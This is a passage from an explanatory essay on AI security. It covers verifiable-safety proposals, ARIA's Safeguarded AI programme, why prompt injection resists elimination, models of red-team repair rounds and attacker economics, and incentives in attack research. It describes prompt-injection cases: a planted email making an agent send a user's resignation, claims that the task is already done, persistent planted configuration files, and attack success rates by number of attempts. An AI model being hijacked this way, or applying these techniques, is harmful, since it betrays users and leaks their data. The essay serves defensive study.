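Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers in the same discussion that the proposal doesn't require a theory of everything harmful. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board. Biologists would decide what is safe, and the synthesiser would need only a proof that it follows the list. This is a good answer for DNA synthesisers, because a board can approve sequences in advance, but nobody can list every acceptable answer from a chatbot. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite the dangers of general AI to show that the approach is important, but rely on closed, well-understood tasks when arguing that it is feasible.

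In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then check them. Their other reply is that if AI systems become able to carry out dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. But such a system's knowledge might be spread across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret, and people couldn't audit a world model like that. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that there may sometimes be a trade-off between accurate models and understandable ones.

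### From gatekeepers to firewalls

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience and build simplified versions that software can verify. It cites early results, such as learned models whose error can be measured, but presents the full approach as a vision.

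The largest practical test is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led until Ammann took over in 2026. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only through gatekeepers that check their outputs. In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plans to develop specialised AI because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking specifications and proofs. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme had turned to cybersecurity.

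ARIA made the change because AI was progressing quickly and better defences were urgently needed. Cybersecurity also has goals that are easier to write down. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between two known points on the internet, such as those that control power grids. Engineers can state exactly which traffic such a firewall should let through without having to define harm.

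ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight current cybersecurity projects, including projects to contain AI agents and protect the code on Android devices. The call for proposals, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), also offered £2–3 million for a team of attackers. They can find weaknesses that a proof misses because they don't have to respect the assumptions in a specification.

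Some of the programme's earlier work on physical systems continues. One team, led by the start-up HASH, is studying how AI could make medicine supplies more reliable. So far it has built mathematical models of supply chains and interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

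## What can a defender do where no guarantee exists?

Companies already sell assistants and browser agents whose goals nobody can state as precisely as a firewall's. Their operators can still look for weaknesses before attackers find them, repair what they find and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This would manage the arms race without ending it, which is how most people handle the security of their houses, according to Lampson.

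### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts what comes next in a single stream of text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", and a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

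AI companies said much the same. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared the problem to online scams and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes security guidance for programmers, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

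A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, with much better results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios when two extra protections were on, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without these protections, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, 129 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

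### Why a fixed filter is not enough

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tries to prove that no fixed set of safeguards can stop every forbidden prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Here the unprovable statements have the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Suppose a checker could prove this about some prompt, with *n* equal to a billion. A short program could search through all possible proofs, find that prompt and print it. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, since it would need only some fixed instructions and the number *n*, so the proved statement would be false.

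This doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion, because a filter can detect a forbidden prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a filter that rejects everything would stop every forbidden prompt, although it would also make the system unusable.

Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. A filter has a limited number of rules, while people can phrase a request in endless ways, and some requests are ambiguous. Someone who asks how people break bank encryption could be a historian, a student or a thief. Nasr and colleagues broke filters, which also supports the conclusion. Vassilev still recommends searching for new attacks and updating the rules, since the new rules may stop a prompt that got past the old ones.

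### Finding and repairing

In October 2026, Majumdar and Chavan worked out what such updates can achieve. Their model starts with a fixed, finite set of attacks and proceeds in rounds of testing and repair. It makes three assumptions:

- In every round, testers have at least a certain fixed chance of finding each attack that still works.
- Developers successfully repair whatever the testers find before the next round.
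- Later updates never undo earlier repairs.

The developers will then eventually block every attack in the set. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, and testers have a 1% chance of finding each one in each round. The chance that a particular attack survives *t* rounds is at most 0.99ᵗ, so the chance that any survives is at most 1,000 × 0.99ᵗ. For 95% confidence that none is left, Majumdar and Chavan's simplified formula gives ln(1,000/0.05)/0.01, or 991 rounds, while solving 1,000 × 0.99ᵗ = 0.05 directly gives 986. At one round a day, either takes about two years and nine months.

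If testers have a 1% chance of finding each attack in a round, the formula gives 1,682 rounds for a million attacks. If the chance falls to 0.1%, it gives 9,904 rounds for just 1,000 attacks. The attacks that are hardest to find therefore matter more than the total number. These figures also assume very productive testers. At 1%, they would find an average of ten attacks out of 1,000 in the first round, or 10,000 out of a million.

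Repairs that block a whole family of attacks help far more than repairs that block one attack each. If there are 1,000 attacks and testers find one at random in each round, with repeats possible, they need an average of about 7,485 rounds to find them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds.

A defender can never block every attack at once if the set of attacks keeps growing. Developers have given language models longer and longer contexts, which makes new attacks possible, such as filling a long prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests. Suppose the list of attacks is endless and developers fix the next one in each round. Every attack eventually stops working, but after a million rounds attack number 1,000,001 still works, and an attacker needs only one. A real product limits the length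 of its input, so its list is finite, but it is far too long for anyone to test.

### What happens in real retraining

OpenAI runs a process like this for its browser agent. It trained a language model to write prompt injections, test them in a simulator and revise them. This automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack it found, a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrains the agent on such attacks and uses them to improve the safeguards around it.

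Retraining can violate all three of Majumdar and Chavan's assumptions. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates the problem with discovery. Researchers ran two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small language model, then retrained the model separately on each program's successful attacks, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. The most successful of three new attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks and the model trained on RL-Hammer's in only 11, even though PISmith's collection was larger. This was a small test on tasks chosen for their weakness, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

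The researchers think that both programs kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. If so, thousands of successful attacks may belong to only a few families, and the chance of finding the other families may be close to zero. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for using new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who revised their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

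Repairs may also fail, or stop working later. Because a language model's answers vary, blocking an attack once proves little. A developer who wants 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time must see it fail 299 times in a row. Majumdar and Chavan also cite evidence that further training can undo earlier safety training. They suggest keeping a growing collection of known attacks and harmless requests, and releasing an update only if it blocks every attack and allows every harmless request. This catches repairs that have stopped working, but only for attacks in the collection.

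### Making attacks unprofitable

A defender doesn't have to block every attack if attacking is unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan describe a game in which the defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees this decision and chooses how much effort to put into searching. If the attacker finds a weakness before the defender does, the attacker earns money until the defender repairs it.

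If the defender finds weaknesses at a rate *m* and repairs break-ins at a rate *μ*, attacking is unprofitable when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

Here *v* is what the attacker earns per week of access, *r* is the rate at which one unit of effort finds weaknesses, and *c* is the cost of that unit.

Suppose access is worth $4,000 a week, and $1,000 buys enough effort to find a weakness in a week on average, so the right-hand side is 4. If the defender also takes an average of a week to find a weakness and another week to repair a break-in, the left-hand side is 1. The attacker's best choice is to spend $1,000, which wins the race half the time and brings in $2,000 on average. If the defender doubles the rates of both finding weaknesses and repairing break-ins, the left-hand side rises to 4 and no amount of effort is profitable for the attacker. Quadrupling either rate alone has the same effect.

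Deterrence may cost more than it is worth. When an attacker's access costs the defender $8,000 a week, deterrence is the best policy only if raising the discovery rate by one per week costs at most $1,000, or raising the repair rate by one per week costs at most $250. At higher prices, the defender is better off accepting some break-ins.

Cheaper repair can shorten break-ins without making them rarer. Suppose raising the discovery rate costs $1,500, and the price of raising the repair rate falls from $4,000 to $2,000. The defender's best response is to buy faster repair and spend less on discovery. The attacker still wins the race a third of the time, but the average break-in lasts 4.3 days instead of 6.1. If the defender had kept the same discovery rate, break-ins would also have become rarer, because faster repair makes searching less rewarding for the attacker.

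The model assumes that an attacker's earnings build up steadily. This is reasonable for an attacker who keeps using a hijacked account. But a stranger who wants Maya's confidential contract gets it as soon as her assistant sends it, so faster repair would not deter that attack.

### What attacks cost

Tests usually count attempts, which only roughly indicate how much an attack costs. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A program can make 100 attempts cheaply.

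An attacker can also use one web page against many agents. Anthropic's own adaptive attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards, down from 7.6% with the old safeguards. If 10,000 agents read a page with an equally effective attack, it would hijack about 140 of them. Anthropic says a 1% success rate is still a meaningful risk.

Attacks on physical systems can take more effort because, as Evtimov and colleagues point out, an attacker who can't edit a camera's images directly has to make or project an object that fools it. Such objects often work in some frames of a video but not in others, and a defender can treat this inconsistency as a warning.

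Evidence from real attacks is mostly about how many there are. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point's detections of hidden instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Attackers evidently think these attempts are worth making, although some of the rise could come from better detection. The figures don't show what attackers spend or earn.

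### When an attack gets through

Operators can limit in advance what a successful attack can do. David C recommends using ordinary software to restrict a model's actions, and repeats the rule that when a model reads someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open Maya's contracts.

David C also advises operators to record enough to recognise an attack, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool requests may reveal an attack before it succeeds. This uses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of compromise recording as an early warning.

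Repairing a deployed model can take a long time. Evtimov and colleagues found that other software often depended on a model's outputs having a particular pattern, so engineers sometimes had to run the old and new versions side by side. They recommend leaving the model alone and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly. They also want a public database of failures, like the one for ordinary software, so that operators can learn from each other's incidents.

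Repairing the model may not be enough for recovery. SmarterArticles describes attackers who plant configuration files that an agent reloads in later sessions, so the operator has to find and remove those too. Some damage is also permanent. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't undo the leak of a contract to a stranger.

### What researchers are rewarded for

Defenders also depend on published research, and Zhang argued in May 2026 that academic rewards favour attacks. Sixteen overviews of the field cited 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security conferences and journals. The papers they cited from AI conferences and journals were more balanced, with 332 on attacks and 297 on defences. In 15 other surveys where Zhang could calculate a ratio, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by an average of 2.15 to 1.

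Zhang suggests that each new AI product gives researchers something new to attack, while a good defence may need engineering or hardware that universities can't easily provide. Publishing an attack helps a defender who can repair the weakness, but it may also help attackers until the repair is made.

The totals depend heavily on which overviews Zhang chose. An overview of black-box attacks cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one of certified robustness cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If duplicates are counted, leaving out the black-box overview would reduce the overall ratio of attack to defence papers from 1.40 to 1.10.

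The gap widened between 2017 and 2022, as the field matured, so Zhang doubts that it exists only because a young field needs to understand attacks first. Zhang partly accepts another explanation, that researchers have already published enough defences and the difficulty is getting them into products. He wants more support for deploying and maintaining defences as well as for inventing them.
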